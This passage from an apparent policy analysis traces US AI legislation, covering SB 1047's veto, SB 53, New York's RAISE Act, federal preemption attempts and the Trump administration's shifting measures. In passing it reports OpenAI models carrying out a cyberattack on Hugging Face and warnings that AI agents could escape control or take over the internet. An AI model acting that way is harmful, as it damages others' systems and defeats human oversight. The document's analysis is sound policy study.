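Courts in some states use software to predict whether a defendant will miss trial or commit another crime if released. In 2019 Greg Chaney, a Republican, proposed that Idaho require proof that such tools were free of bias. Opponents replied that racial bias in the software was speculative. Chaney dropped the proof requirement but kept a provision letting the public inspect the documents behind the tools, with no exception for trade secrets. The Republican-dominated legislature passed the bill unanimously.

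The bill also had an unusual supporter in the American Bail Coalition, which helped draft it. The coalition represents companies that insure bail, and risk-assessment software threatens their business because courts can use it to release defendants without bail. Republicans who usually listen to business were in this case hearing from an industry that wanted regulation.

Supporters of Colorado's party-line insurance law, by contrast, said it would prevent racial discrimination, an issue the parties were already far apart on. The law's strictness does not explain the difference from Idaho, because Colorado only required insurers to test their systems and report the results, with no enforcement. Votes in Illinois followed a similar pattern. In 2019, legislators from both parties voted to make employers tell applicants when AI would review their video interviews. Two years later, some Republicans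 voted against an amendment that made certain employers report applicants' race, although it had no enforcement provisions either.

By talking about secret software instead of racial bias, Chaney moved the bill away from criminal justice and toward the government's use of technology in general, an example of subsystem shopping. A witness from the American Civil Liberties Union helped by describing Idaho's trouble with Medicaid algorithms, which interested some legislators who had opposed the bill. In Colorado, sponsors of the 2022 facial recognition law avoided a debate purely about policing by writing it to cover schools as well as police.

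The four triggers often occur together, so four laws cannot show which one matters most. The laws do suggest that agreement on a bill about catastrophic AI risk should have been easier in 2024, because neither party was closely identified with that problem. But a bill that regulated frontier developers directly would use the kind of formal tool that most Republicans in the survey did not want.

### What SB 1047 required

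Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill covered harms such as biological weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and mass casualties. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) opens with a warning from current and former AI company employees that losing control of AI systems could result in human extinction.

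The bill applied to models that cost at least $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. No public model was that large when Wiener introduced the bill. The bill also covered modified versions of such models if another company had spent at least $10 million on them.

CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024) sets out the duties in the final version of the bill. Before training a covered model, a developer would have to write a safety plan and build in a way to shut the model down. The bill barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a critical harm, and required them to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026. It let the state attorney general sue developers that violated it and protected employees who reported dangers. It also required cloud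 companies to check customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model.

Wiener made large concessions before the final vote. He removed the threat of perjury charges for false safety certifications and a proposed state agency called the Frontier Model Division, and he adopted a "reasonable care" standard. Kohler and Klaus (2024), in *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance*, point out that American negligence law already requires companies to take reasonable care that their products don't harm others. In their view, the bill mostly spelled out how a frontier developer should meet an existing duty.

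### A fight among Democrats and technologists

SB 1047's three sponsors had different political backgrounds. The Center for AI Safety works on catastrophic risks, Encode Justice is a youth group, and Economic Security California Action is a progressive organization concerned with corporate power. When the Assembly passed the bill, Economic Security California Action's *Assembly Advances SB1047 Positioning California as the Leader in AI Safety* (2024) accused "Big Tech" of putting profits over the public interest for decades. The group also got CalCompute, a proposed public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups, into the bill.

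AI companies disagreed about SB 1047. Three of the largest, OpenAI, Google and Meta, opposed it, although opponents often accused large AI companies of wanting the bill in order to burden smaller competitors. Elon Musk, who owned the competing company xAI, supported it. Anthropic asked for changes and then told Newsom that the bill's benefits likely outweighed its costs.

Opposition to SB 1047 grew quickly. A legislative analysis from the spring listed 41 supporters and nine opponents, and all nine opponents were business or trade associations. By the end of August, opponents outnumbered supporters by more than three to one, according to Pluribus News' *AI advocacy signals new tech industry lobbying chapter in California*. Andreessen Horowitz led the most public part of the campaign against the bill. Start-ups worried that if Meta and other developers could be held liable for what other people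 did with their models, they would stop releasing ones that anyone could download and modify.

Many prominent opponents of the bill were Democrats, including Nancy Pelosi and San Francisco's mayor, London Breed. Eight California Democrats in the US House also asked Newsom to veto it. Two of them, Anna Eshoo and Nanette Díaz Barragán, had cast the only committee votes against the federal privacy bill in 2022, when California officials were defending the state's own privacy law. Their support for California's right to regulate technology seems to have depended on the particular law.

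Some critics on the left thought the bill addressed the wrong harms. One of them, Hanna, complained to KQED that legislators had paid too much attention to existential risk and too little to discrimination. A separate bill on AI discrimination failed in the same session after the Senate weakened it and its author withdrew it.

Votes on the bill became less lopsided as lobbying increased, even though Wiener was weakening it. FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) shows that the Senate first passed it 32–1 in May. Three Assembly committees then approved it 8–0, 9–1 and 11–3. On August 28 the full Assembly passed it 48–16, and the Senate accepted the Assembly's changes the next day, 30–9.

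The Assembly vote was closer than the final total suggests. A bill needs 41 votes there, a majority of all 80 seats, so not voting has the same effect as voting no. Ghaffary (2024) reported a first count of 41–9, exactly enough to pass, and other members recorded their votes later. The *Assembly Journal* (California State Assembly, 2024) lists the names, which divide by party as follows.

| Assembly, August 28, 2024 | Yes | No | Did not vote |
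|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 46 | 7 | 9 |
| Republicans | 2 | 9 | 6 |

Among members who voted, 87% of Democrats and 18% of Republicans supported the bill, an alignment of +0.69. On the votes test, this is strong evidence that the bill fit the left–right divide. But there were too few Republicans to block the bill alone, and the governor, who could stop it, was a Democrat under pressure mostly from other Democrats and their donors.

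Legislators split by party over the bill, but voters had not yet done so, as with GM food labels. Supporters and opponents had accused each other of biased polling, so people from both sides agreed on neutral wording for a new poll. In that poll, Californians favored the bill 62% to 25%, with strong support in both parties, according to Astral Codex Ten, a newsletter by Scott Alexander, who sympathized with the bill's supporters.

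### Newsom's veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" and rejected the view that California should leave the problem to the federal government. He objected that the bill singled out the largest models. He argued that smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous, while a large model used for a harmless task would face strict rules.

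Newsom's objection to the bill's computing threshold has some merit. The computing power used to train a model is an imperfect measure of its danger, and developers keep finding ways to build capable models with less of it. But supporters had chosen a high threshold largely to protect start-ups, and almost nobody was asking Newsom for a bill that also covered small models. Alexander called the reasoning insincere. The frontier AI law Newsom signed a year later has the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations, which supports that suspicion.

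Alexander suspected that donors had persuaded Newsom. The investor Ron Conway, who apparently lobbied against SB 1047, had given $200,000 to help Newsom survive a recall election in 2021. This evidence is circumstantial, and the industry's importance to California gave Newsom an obvious reason of his own to side with it. In his veto message, he noted that the state was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. Adam Kovacevich of the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, had predicted that Newsom would veto the bill because he saw the industry as a "crown jewel" of the state's economy.

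Other Democratic governors were more cautious than their legislatures. Pluribus News reports that Colorado's Jared Polis reluctantly signed a broad AI law in 2024 and that Connecticut's Ned Lamont effectively killed a similar bill by threatening to veto it. Governors answer for a state's whole economy, so a large employer's threat to leave may worry them more than it worries a legislator from a safe district.

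Investors did not seem to think the veto had spared the industry a very large loss. Shares in Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet and Microsoft rose about 0.5% on average afterward, the same as the Nasdaq index. Prediction market prices had implied a one-in-three chance that the bill would become law. If the law would have cut these companies' value by 3%, removing that chance should have raised their shares by about 1% relative to the market. Ordinary daily movements can hide an effect of that size, so the share prices are evidence only against predictions of a very large loss. They also can't rule out harm to start-ups.

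### Cautious about AI, keen on other technology

Opponents of SB 1047 often called its supporters enemies of progress, which was a poor description of many people who had worried about AI risk for years. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who opposed the bill, described the AI safety movement as pro-science, "techno-optimist" and generally skeptical of large government interventions in the economy. He had a reason to be generous because he was trying to win these people over, but as an opponent of the bill he had no reason to hide any hostility to technology he had seen in them.

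The list of early supporters is evidence for his claim. Besides AI safety organizations, it included several AI companies, such as Elicit and Imbue, and venture funds that invest in new technology. The Foresight Institute, another supporter, started in the 1980s to promote nanotechnology. Wiener is best known for making it easier to build housing. The Center for AI Safety's letter for the bill praised AI's potential in health care and science, though any group lobbying California legislators had reason to do so.

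Spending is better evidence of AI safety supporters' views on technology than letters are. Open Philanthropy, for years the largest funder of AI safety organizations, announced a $120 million fund in 2025 to speed up economic growth and scientific progress. It has also helped pay for research on genetically modified mosquitoes that could reduce malaria, work that people who object to genetic engineering in general would be unlikely to fund.

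The evidence on nuclear power and GM crops is mostly about individuals. Musk has urged governments to keep nuclear plants open. Peter Singer, a philosopher whose work inspired effective altruism, has defended golden rice, a crop genetically modified to prevent vitamin A deficiency. But Singer is not mainly an AI safety advocate, and the views of a few well-known people cannot establish what most supporters think. A survey of AI safety supporters' views on all three technologies would be much more useful.

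A person can consistently favor nuclear power and still want strict rules for frontier AI. A reactor accident does terrible but limited damage, and governments can learn from it. Someone who thinks an AI system could permanently escape human control may doubt that they would get a second chance. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, made this argument in an essay written partly in response to Andreessen's manifesto. He shares much of Andreessen's enthusiasm for technology but regards AI as an exception. On this view, the burden of proof depends on how bad and how reversible the worst outcome is, so the old pro-innovation and precautionary coalitions need not carry over to AI.

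The wider coalition for SB 1047 included the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, an ironworkers' council and the progressive group Indivisible. SAG-AFTRA's members worried about AI copying their voices and taking their work, and according to Ball, some of the actors dismissed catastrophic risk altogether. After the veto, some safety advocates considered joining unions and other critics of AI behind a much broader bill. Ball feared that this would turn AI safety into "just another generic left-wing cause" and proposed breaking SB 1047 into smaller pieces instead, such as transparency, whistleblower protection and audits. Alexander doubted that opponents would accept a weaker bill, since they had ignored the earlier concessions.

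### The laws that passed

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he appointed experts to advise him on AI, including Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had opposed the bill. Their June 2025 report recommended more transparency, whistleblower protections and a system for reporting incidents. Wiener adapted his new, narrower bill, SB 53, to those recommendations, and Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

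SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. These incidents include losing control of a model when this causes death or injury. The strictest rules apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which excludes nearly all start-ups. Anthropic endorsed the bill, and other AI companies resisted it much less than they had resisted SB 1047 in 2024.

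Two Democrats, Alex Bores and Andrew Gounardes, sponsored New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which the legislature passed in June 2025. The legislature's version barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul, also a Democrat, signed the act in December 2025 only after the sponsors agreed to amendments that brought it close to California's SB 53. The amended law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

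| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No release if the risk is unreasonable | Yes | No | No |
| Ability to shut the model down | Yes | No | No |
| Outside audits | Yearly | No | No |
| Deadline for reporting most incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | 10% of the cost of computing power for training, then 30% | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

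The legislators gave up the provisions that would have limited what companies could do. Under the laws that passed, a developer can release a model it considers dangerous as long as it publishes an honest plan, follows it and reports what goes wrong. A $1 million fine is also trivial for a company with $500 million in revenue. Losing the audits may matter most. Kohler and Klaus had recommended keeping them to check whether companies' disclosures were accurate, and without them the state depends heavily on whistleblowers.

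The new laws still have some force, because courts and journalists can hold a company to its published plan and ordinary negligence law still applies when a model causes harm. A weaker bill did win over opponents, which Alexander had doubted, but only after large concessions. Jacobson and colleagues found the same pattern in Idaho and Illinois, where transparency measures passed easily and stronger ones ran into difficulty. In California and New York, Democratic governors insisted on the softer approach.

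### Republican states

Republican legislatures have regulated AI too, though mostly for other reasons. Utah's 2024 law requires businesses that use generative AI to deal with customers to say so if asked. It also set up a state office that can temporarily relax rules for companies testing new products. A 2025 Utah law restricts what mental health chatbots can do with users' information. Both laws protect consumers without restricting how companies develop frontier models.

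Texas shows how a bill's definition of the problem and its choice of regulatory tool can trigger partisan reactions. Giovanni Capriglione, a Republican, first proposed a broad bill that would have required companies to assess important AI systems for discrimination, much like Colorado's 2024 law. Business groups and conservatives objected. The version that Governor Greg Abbott signed in June 2025 bans companies from building AI systems with the intent to discriminate, encourage self-harm or help people commit crimes. Software that accidentally disadvantages a racial group does not violate the ban, and companies have 60 days to fix a violation. Like Chaney in Idaho, Capriglione got his bill through a Republican legislature after removing most of its language on bias.

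In Florida, Governor Ron DeSantis called for an AI "bill of rights" in December 2025, with parental controls on chatbots and limits on the use of people's data. The Republican Senate passed a version, but the Republican House, whose leaders preferred to leave AI to the federal government, did not take it up in the regular 2026 session. Like Newsom, who had sided with the industry, DeSantis opposed members of his own party, but he did so in support of regulation.

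Utah came closest to a Republican version of SB 53. In 2026 Doug Fiefia, a Republican who had worked at Google, proposed a bill requiring frontier developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks and protecting children. The bill did not address racial bias and relied mainly on transparency, as Idaho's law had, so it should have had a good chance in a Republican legislature, but it failed after the White House opposed it.

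## Federal preemption and the Trump administration's change of course

The White House was able to help defeat Utah's frontier AI bill because Republicans run Utah. It has far less influence in California and New York, whose laws affect frontier developers most. Congress could override those laws, but in 2025 it twice failed to do so. Meanwhile, the Trump administration, which took office promising to leave AI companies alone, began to restrict some of their models.

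### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation as part of President Trump's tax and immigration bill. According to Goodwin's *Federal AI Moratorium Dies on the Vine* (2025), it would have stopped more than 1,000 AI bills in state legislatures. The moratorium came with no federal rules to replace the state ones, whereas supporters of labels on genetically modified food had at least received a federal requirement when they lost Vermont's in 2016.

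Republicans put the moratorium in the tax bill because the Senate could pass that bill through reconciliation, a procedure for budget bills that needs a simple majority instead of 60 votes. They did not need Democratic votes, so they did not have to offer Democrats anything. But a reconciliation bill may contain only provisions that affect the federal budget. Ted Cruz of Texas, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore rewrote the moratorium so that states that regulated AI could not draw on a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure, according to Insurance Journal (2025).

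Republicans held 53 of the 100 seats, so Cruz could lose only three of them if all 47 Democrats and independents voted to remove the moratorium. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee was an obvious candidate to defect, because her state had passed a law in 2024 to protect musicians from AI imitations of their voices. At the end of June she and Cruz agreed to cut the moratorium to five years. Under their agreement, states could still protect artists' voices and children online if their laws did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI.

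This condition might have left the exceptions with almost no effect. Any law on what chatbots may say to children burdens the companies that run them, and courts would have had to decide how much of a burden the condition allowed. Blackburn abandoned the deal less than 24 hours after making it. In a floor speech quoted in IAPP's *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law as compromise falls through*, she listed bills on privacy and AI that Congress had failed to pass and pointed out that the states had acted.

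Blackburn then joined Democrats Maria Cantwell and Ed Markey and Republican Susan Collins in proposing to remove the moratorium (Route Fifty, *Senate overwhelmingly passes amendment removing state AI moratorium*, 2025). The Senate voted 99–1 to remove it shortly after 4 a.m. on July 1. Thom Tillis, a retiring Republican from North Carolina, cast the only vote to keep the moratorium. Later that day he voted against the tax bill, which passed 51–50.

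The margin exaggerates the opposition. Cruz voted to remove the moratorium, even though he told the Senate that Trump had called the compromise "a terrific agreement". Once Blackburn withdrew her support, the remaining supporters probably expected to lose and saw no reason to go on record for an unpopular provision. Removing it also made the tax bill easier to pass, because some conservative Republicans were uncomfortable voting for a bill that contained it, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation. The vote is good evidence that the moratorium lacked a majority, but it doesn't show how many senators would have opposed it in a close contest.

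### What the opponents wanted instead

Some opponents were defending the power of the states. Arkansas's governor, Sarah Huckabee Sanders, who had been Trump's press secretary, led a letter from 17 Republican governors against the moratorium. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a populist Republican from Georgia, had voted for the House bill but said in June that she had not known the moratorium was in it and would have voted no if she had. People in this group could oppose federal preemption without wanting any AI regulation.

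Advocates for children and artists had a narrower complaint. They depended on state laws because Congress had passed few of its own. Blackburn said states should stay free to act until Congress passed laws on children's safety and online privacy, which implies she would accept preemption afterward. By the end of 2025 she was promoting a national AI framework that would override some state laws.

Groups worried about AI risk opposed the moratorium because California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act were then before those states' legislatures, and no comparable federal law existed. Google and OpenAI wanted Congress to take AI regulation away from the states, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also opposed the moratorium, arguing in the New York Times that a ten-year ban was too blunt. He wanted a federal transparency standard first.

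Senate Democrats mostly talked about consumer protection. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, Cantwell cited state laws on robocalls, deepfakes and self-driving cars, but did not mention loss of control over AI. She also said the vote would let senators work together on a federal framework. Democrats also had a reason unrelated to AI to oppose the moratorium, since all of them opposed the tax bill that contained it.

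These groups united to block Congress from preempting state laws without offering anything in return, but any particular offer would have divided them. A federal child-safety law combined with preemption might have satisfied Blackburn, but safety groups would have lost SB 53. A federal law on frontier models might have satisfied some safety groups, but Greene and the governors would still have objected to losing state power, and many Republicans would have objected to the regulation.

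### The December 2025 order

Republican leaders tried again in November to preempt state AI laws, this time through the annual defense bill, and failed again. While they were still trying, a draft executive order against those laws leaked on November 20, according to DLA Piper's *New Executive Order aims to preempt state AI regulation* (2025). Trump signed the final version on December 11.

Trump's executive order told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws and told the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered most burdensome. States on the list could lose some federal broadband money. A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order, so companies would still have to obey each law unless a court struck it down.

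The order also asked officials to draft a preemption law for Congress. Moore & Van Allen's *President Trump Takes Aim at State Artificial Intelligence Regulation with Limited Exceptions* lists the areas the draft was to leave to the states: child safety, most rules on data centers, and state governments' own use of AI. In March 2026 the White House published a legislative framework. Its subjects included protecting children, strengthening communities, supporting creators and defending free speech, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026).

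The administration seems to have learned from the 99–1 vote which opponents it needed to win over. It offered something to parents, artists and towns worried about data centers. It made no similar exception for state laws on catastrophic risk, perhaps because fewer Republican senators supported safety groups.

### Federal bills in 2026

By September 2026, several much more ambitious proposals were before Congress. In *Washington's AI paralysis*, Basu (2026) thought agreement on federal regulation was "almost unimaginable" that year and probably until early 2029, whichever party controlled Congress.

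The independent senator Bernie Sanders and the Democratic representative Greg Casar proposed to ban superintelligence, pause advanced AI development and punish violators with up to 20 years in prison. John Thune, the Senate Republican leader, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were working on a narrower plan that would require companies to test their models for catastrophic risks and report the results. Ruben Gallego, a Democrat whom the crypto industry had helped elect, wanted a bipartisan committee that could subpoena witnesses.

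Thune's involvement matters because the majority leader largely controls what the Senate votes on. But the House Speaker, Mike Johnson, rejected an emergency moratorium on AI development and argued that companies worried about its pace could slow down on their own. He said he would recall the House to vote "if we had the solution", and wanted Trump, congressional leaders and the heads of the AI companies to meet in the meantime. Democrats agreed the matter was urgent but had no common plan either.

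In October Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. The draft combined federal safety rules with preemption of some state laws, much like the bargain over GM labels, but the federal rules were weak. To block a model, the government would have had to convince a court that a catastrophic risk was imminent, whereas SB 1047 would have made developers responsible for not releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. The draft also would not have required outside evaluators to have a license. After safety advocates objected, Anthropic conceded that the preemption clause was imprecise and promised to rewrite it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

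The reaction shows how hard it is to win support for preemption by offering safety rules in return. Democrats and safety groups already have SB 53 and the RAISE Act, so a federal law has to be clearly stronger than both to be worth the trade. Republicans also had to consider whether Trump would veto the resulting bill.

### From deregulation to export controls

In January 2025 Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 order on AI. That order had required developers to tell the government about safety tests on models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, the threshold that SB 1047 and SB 53 also used. Trump called Biden's order an "attempt to paralyze this industry" in his own December order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

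The administration's practice began to change in the spring of 2026, mainly because of Anthropic's Mythos models, which are unusually good at finding security flaws in software. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent worried about what the models could do to the financial system. White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles took his worries seriously and helped reopen contact with Anthropic, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). In May, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluate new models before release, as the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026) reported.

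Officials disagreed about how much further to go. TechCentral.ie describes a group of "AI hawks", including Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and the Pentagon official Emil Michael, who wanted tighter restrictions on models like Mythos to keep them from China. Wiles and Bessent preferred a system in which companies would voluntarily show the government their models first. Trump was about to order such a system in May but postponed it. According to The Daily Beast's *Rift Emerges Inside White House Over AI Regulation*, David Sacks, a technology investor and Trump's former chief AI adviser, talked him out of it. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) contrasts the billionaires' success with the support for AI regulation among much of Trump's own movement.

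Trump signed a weaker version of the order on June 2. Companies would give the government access to new models up to 30 days before release, instead of the 90 days in the earlier draft, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026). The order also set up a clearinghouse for companies and the government to share information about software flaws. Both were voluntary, and the order disclaimed any power to require licenses. Its opening paragraph attributes American leadership in AI partly to a refusal to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation" (White House, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026).

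Less than two weeks later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposed export controls on Anthropic by letter. Amazon had raised safety concerns about Anthropic with Bessent beforehand. The controls barred foreigners from using Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, according to the Brennan Center (2026). Anthropic withdrew Fable and Mythos altogether, presumably because a company that serves the public cannot easily tell which users are foreign. The withdrawal was temporary, but it showed that the government could take a leading model off the market this way.

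Anthropic's relations with the administration were already bad. It had insisted on limits to military uses of its models, and the Pentagon had tried to label the company a security risk. One critic in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* doubted that officials were seriously frightened by the model and thought they were punishing an enemy. That may be partly true, but it does not explain why the administration also pressured OpenAI. On June 26 OpenAI confirmed that, under this pressure, it would first release GPT-5.6 only to organizations the government had vetted. It said such a process should not become "the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026).

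*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the liberal Center for American Progress, argues that the administration's review framework is voluntary in name only. A fellow at the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation had reached much the same conclusion in June, in *What Should Be Done* (2026). The administration finished the framework in August but did not publish it, so outsiders could not tell which models needed review or what would make one fail.

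Officials used export controls partly because they had few other tools. Just Security points out that a mandatory licensing system needs a basis in law and that the June order did not invoke one. Congress has given the Commerce Department broad power to keep sensitive technology from foreigners, but no general power to stop an unsafe product from reaching Americans. Treating frontier AI as an export-control matter was a form of subsystem shopping by the executive branch, and it gave control to Lutnick's Commerce Department. *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* (Curi, 2026) quotes an unnamed source who dismisses the rival White House science office as a shop of "thinkers" with no comparable authority.

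### A hoax and then an accord

In July OpenAI models carried out a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September Amodei called for slower development and warned that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet. Altman publicly agreed that slowing down would be worth the downsides. These events made the administration's position harder to defend, though they came too late to explain the June measures.

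At first, Trump attacked the people warning about AI. On September 14 he wrote that AI needed no guardrail except "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Boak (2026) reported in *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* that he blamed a "SICK conspiracy" for efforts to limit the technology. He also accused Democrats of stoking panic and compared fears about AI to the Russia investigation and climate change, according to Basu (2026) in *I am the Hoax Buster*.

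Trump's senior officials, however, had been meeting almost daily for months to plan possible guardrails, according to Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* (2026). On September 29, 15 days after the "conspiracy" posts, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general.

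The one-page Accord sets out "four layers of controls and auditing", including checks by outsiders and supervision by independent board members, and mentions that laws or regulations might follow. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the people who had disagreed before the signing still disagreed afterward. Amodei called the Accord "a start", while Sacks presented it as proof that the companies had accepted responsibility.

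In October Trump announced a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission. On December 3 the White House published dates for the companies' commitments, which are listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By the end of 2026 each company should have formed a safety team, hired an outside auditor and announced a plan for technical controls. By the end of January 2027 it should have minimum internal standards in place and aim to have independent board members meet to review them. The commitments remain voluntary, and the dates include no deadline for the auditors to finish.

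| Date | Measure | Legal force over companies |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Revoked Biden's AI order | Ended a reporting duty |
| June 2, 2026 | Ordered a framework for access before release | None |
| June 2026 | Imposed export controls on Anthropic | Binding |
| June 2026 | Pressed OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 | None formally |
| September 29, 2026 | Signed the Accord with six companies | None |
| December 3, 2026 | Set dates for auditors and controls | None |

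### Did Trump reverse his party's position?

Zaller's example of Nixon and price controls suggests that if Trump had publicly endorsed AI regulation, Republicans who had opposed it would have supported it too.

Trump has not given his supporters a cue to back new AI laws. In his most memorable statement about AI risk, he told them that worrying about AI was a Democratic hoax, a message that could turn the risk into a party issue. Two weeks later he met with Amodei and signed a safety pact. A loyal Republican could conclude either that the danger was invented or that the president had dealt with it, and neither conclusion is a reason to support a new law.

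The Republicans who have moved toward regulation seem to have done so without Trump. Blackburn abandoned a compromise that he liked. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri was investigating AI's "existential risk" in September while Trump was denying that the risk existed. Mike Rogers, a Trump ally running for the Senate in Michigan, said Amodei's warning had convinced him that "we must slow down development".

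Trump's influence is easier to see where Republicans held back from regulating AI. The White House helped stop the Utah bill, and Johnson repeated Sacks's argument that companies could slow themselves down. The threat of a veto also discourages Republicans from working on a safety bill. So far Trump has kept his party from regulating AI, but he could not get it to override the states. He has not tried to persuade it to accept strict federal rules, so nobody knows whether he could.

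### Security powers without a regulator

The June measures are better explained as a use of powers that Republicans had long accepted for national security, by an administration that still opposed regulating business. On September 14 Trump rejected guardrails and, in the same round of posts, boasted of having stopped Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things, apparently seeing no contradiction. Earlier that month his officials were urging other G20 countries not to create AI regulators.

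In May, officials described Emil Michael as a hawk who wanted tighter restrictions on Mythos-type models. By October, *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) placed him with Sacks among those wary of new regulation and of slowing development. He may have changed his mind, but the two positions are compatible. Someone who mainly fears China can want both to keep a dangerous model out of Chinese hands and to have American companies build the next one as fast as possible.

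National security explains only part of the administration's change of course. Bessent was worried about banks, which both criminals and foreign governments could attack. Officials also debated creating a body like FINRA, the industry-funded organization that regulates American stockbrokers. The Accord deals with how companies control their own models, which is much closer to the AI risk concerns behind SB 53 than to export policy. An administration that cared only about China would have had little reason to ask for safety teams and outside auditors.

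All of these measures except the export controls still avoided mandatory rules. The disagreement within the administration is partly about who has access to Trump. Sacks, his former aide Sriram Krishnan and Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the task force, all came from technology investing, and Krishnan and Kupor had worked at Andreessen Horowitz. Hawley, Blackburn and other populists have more influence in Congress and the states than in the White House. The departure of Wiles, who had coordinated AI policy for eight months, has left a gap, according to The Information's *White House Moves to Fill 'Void' on AI and Cyber Policy*.

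Kupor argues that fixed legislation would quickly become obsolete. He and other officials think outside audits and reports to company boards can serve much of the purpose of a regulator, because securities law exposes companies to lawsuits if they mislead investors about their safety controls. This could make the Accord partly enforceable without a new agency. But securities law protects investors from false statements, so a company that honestly disclosed a dangerous model would face little legal risk under it. The task force has 120 days to finish its work, so it has until early 2027 to decide whether to ask Congress for anything more.

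## Joint opposition to AI from the left and the right

The day after Trump blamed a "SICK conspiracy" for efforts to limit AI, Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon both attended a conference in Washington on the dangers of AI. Sanders calls himself a democratic socialist. Bannon was Trump's chief strategist in 2017 and hosts *War Room*, a show popular with Trump's populist supporters. They disagree on most political issues, but both oppose superintelligence and new data centers.

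### The Statement on Superintelligence

The alliance first drew wide attention on October 22, 2025, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, released its Statement on Superintelligence. The one-sentence statement, reprinted in CAIS's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence," to be lifted only once scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and controllably and the public strongly supports doing so.

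Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, a conservative talk radio host, both signed the call for a ban on superintelligence. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* also lists Susan Rice, who was President Obama's national security adviser, and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Other signers included the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and left-leaning entertainers such as Joseph Gordon-Levitt. Soon after the release, the Future of Life Institute had counted almost 65,000 signatures. The politicians it highlighted, including seven former members of Congress from both parties, were all out of office, so none could introduce a bill.

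The statement's introduction describes superintelligence as AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. But the statement gives no test for when a system has reached that level or is about to. It also doesn't say who would enforce the ban, what the penalties would be or whether the United States should stop if China did not. The "strong public buy-in" it requires could mean a referendum, an act of Congress or a favorable poll. The statement could therefore be signed both by people who want a permanent ban and by people who expect scientists to meet the safety condition within five years.

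The introduction also lists different dangers, from economic obsolescence and lost liberties to threats to national security and human extinction. A signer needed to believe in only one of them. This vagueness helped the institute collect signatures, but it makes them weak evidence that the signers agree on a law.

The institute released a poll with the statement. According to Futurism's *Steves Unite*, about 64% of Americans thought nobody should build superintelligence until someone could show it was safe or controllable, and only 5% favored fast, unregulated development. An organization campaigning for a ban paid for the poll, and few people will say yes to building something dangerous before anyone has shown it to be safe. The poll is weak evidence of how many people would accept the drawbacks of a ban.

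The Star's *US right-wing media figures, tech pioneers call for superintelligent AI ban* (2025) described Bannon's support for a ban as a possible sign of growing unease on the populist right, at a time when people with ties to Silicon Valley held influential jobs in the Trump administration. Bannon's interest was not new, as his show *War Room* had for years employed a correspondent, Joe Allen, to cover "transhumanism", the idea of using technology to surpass human limits.

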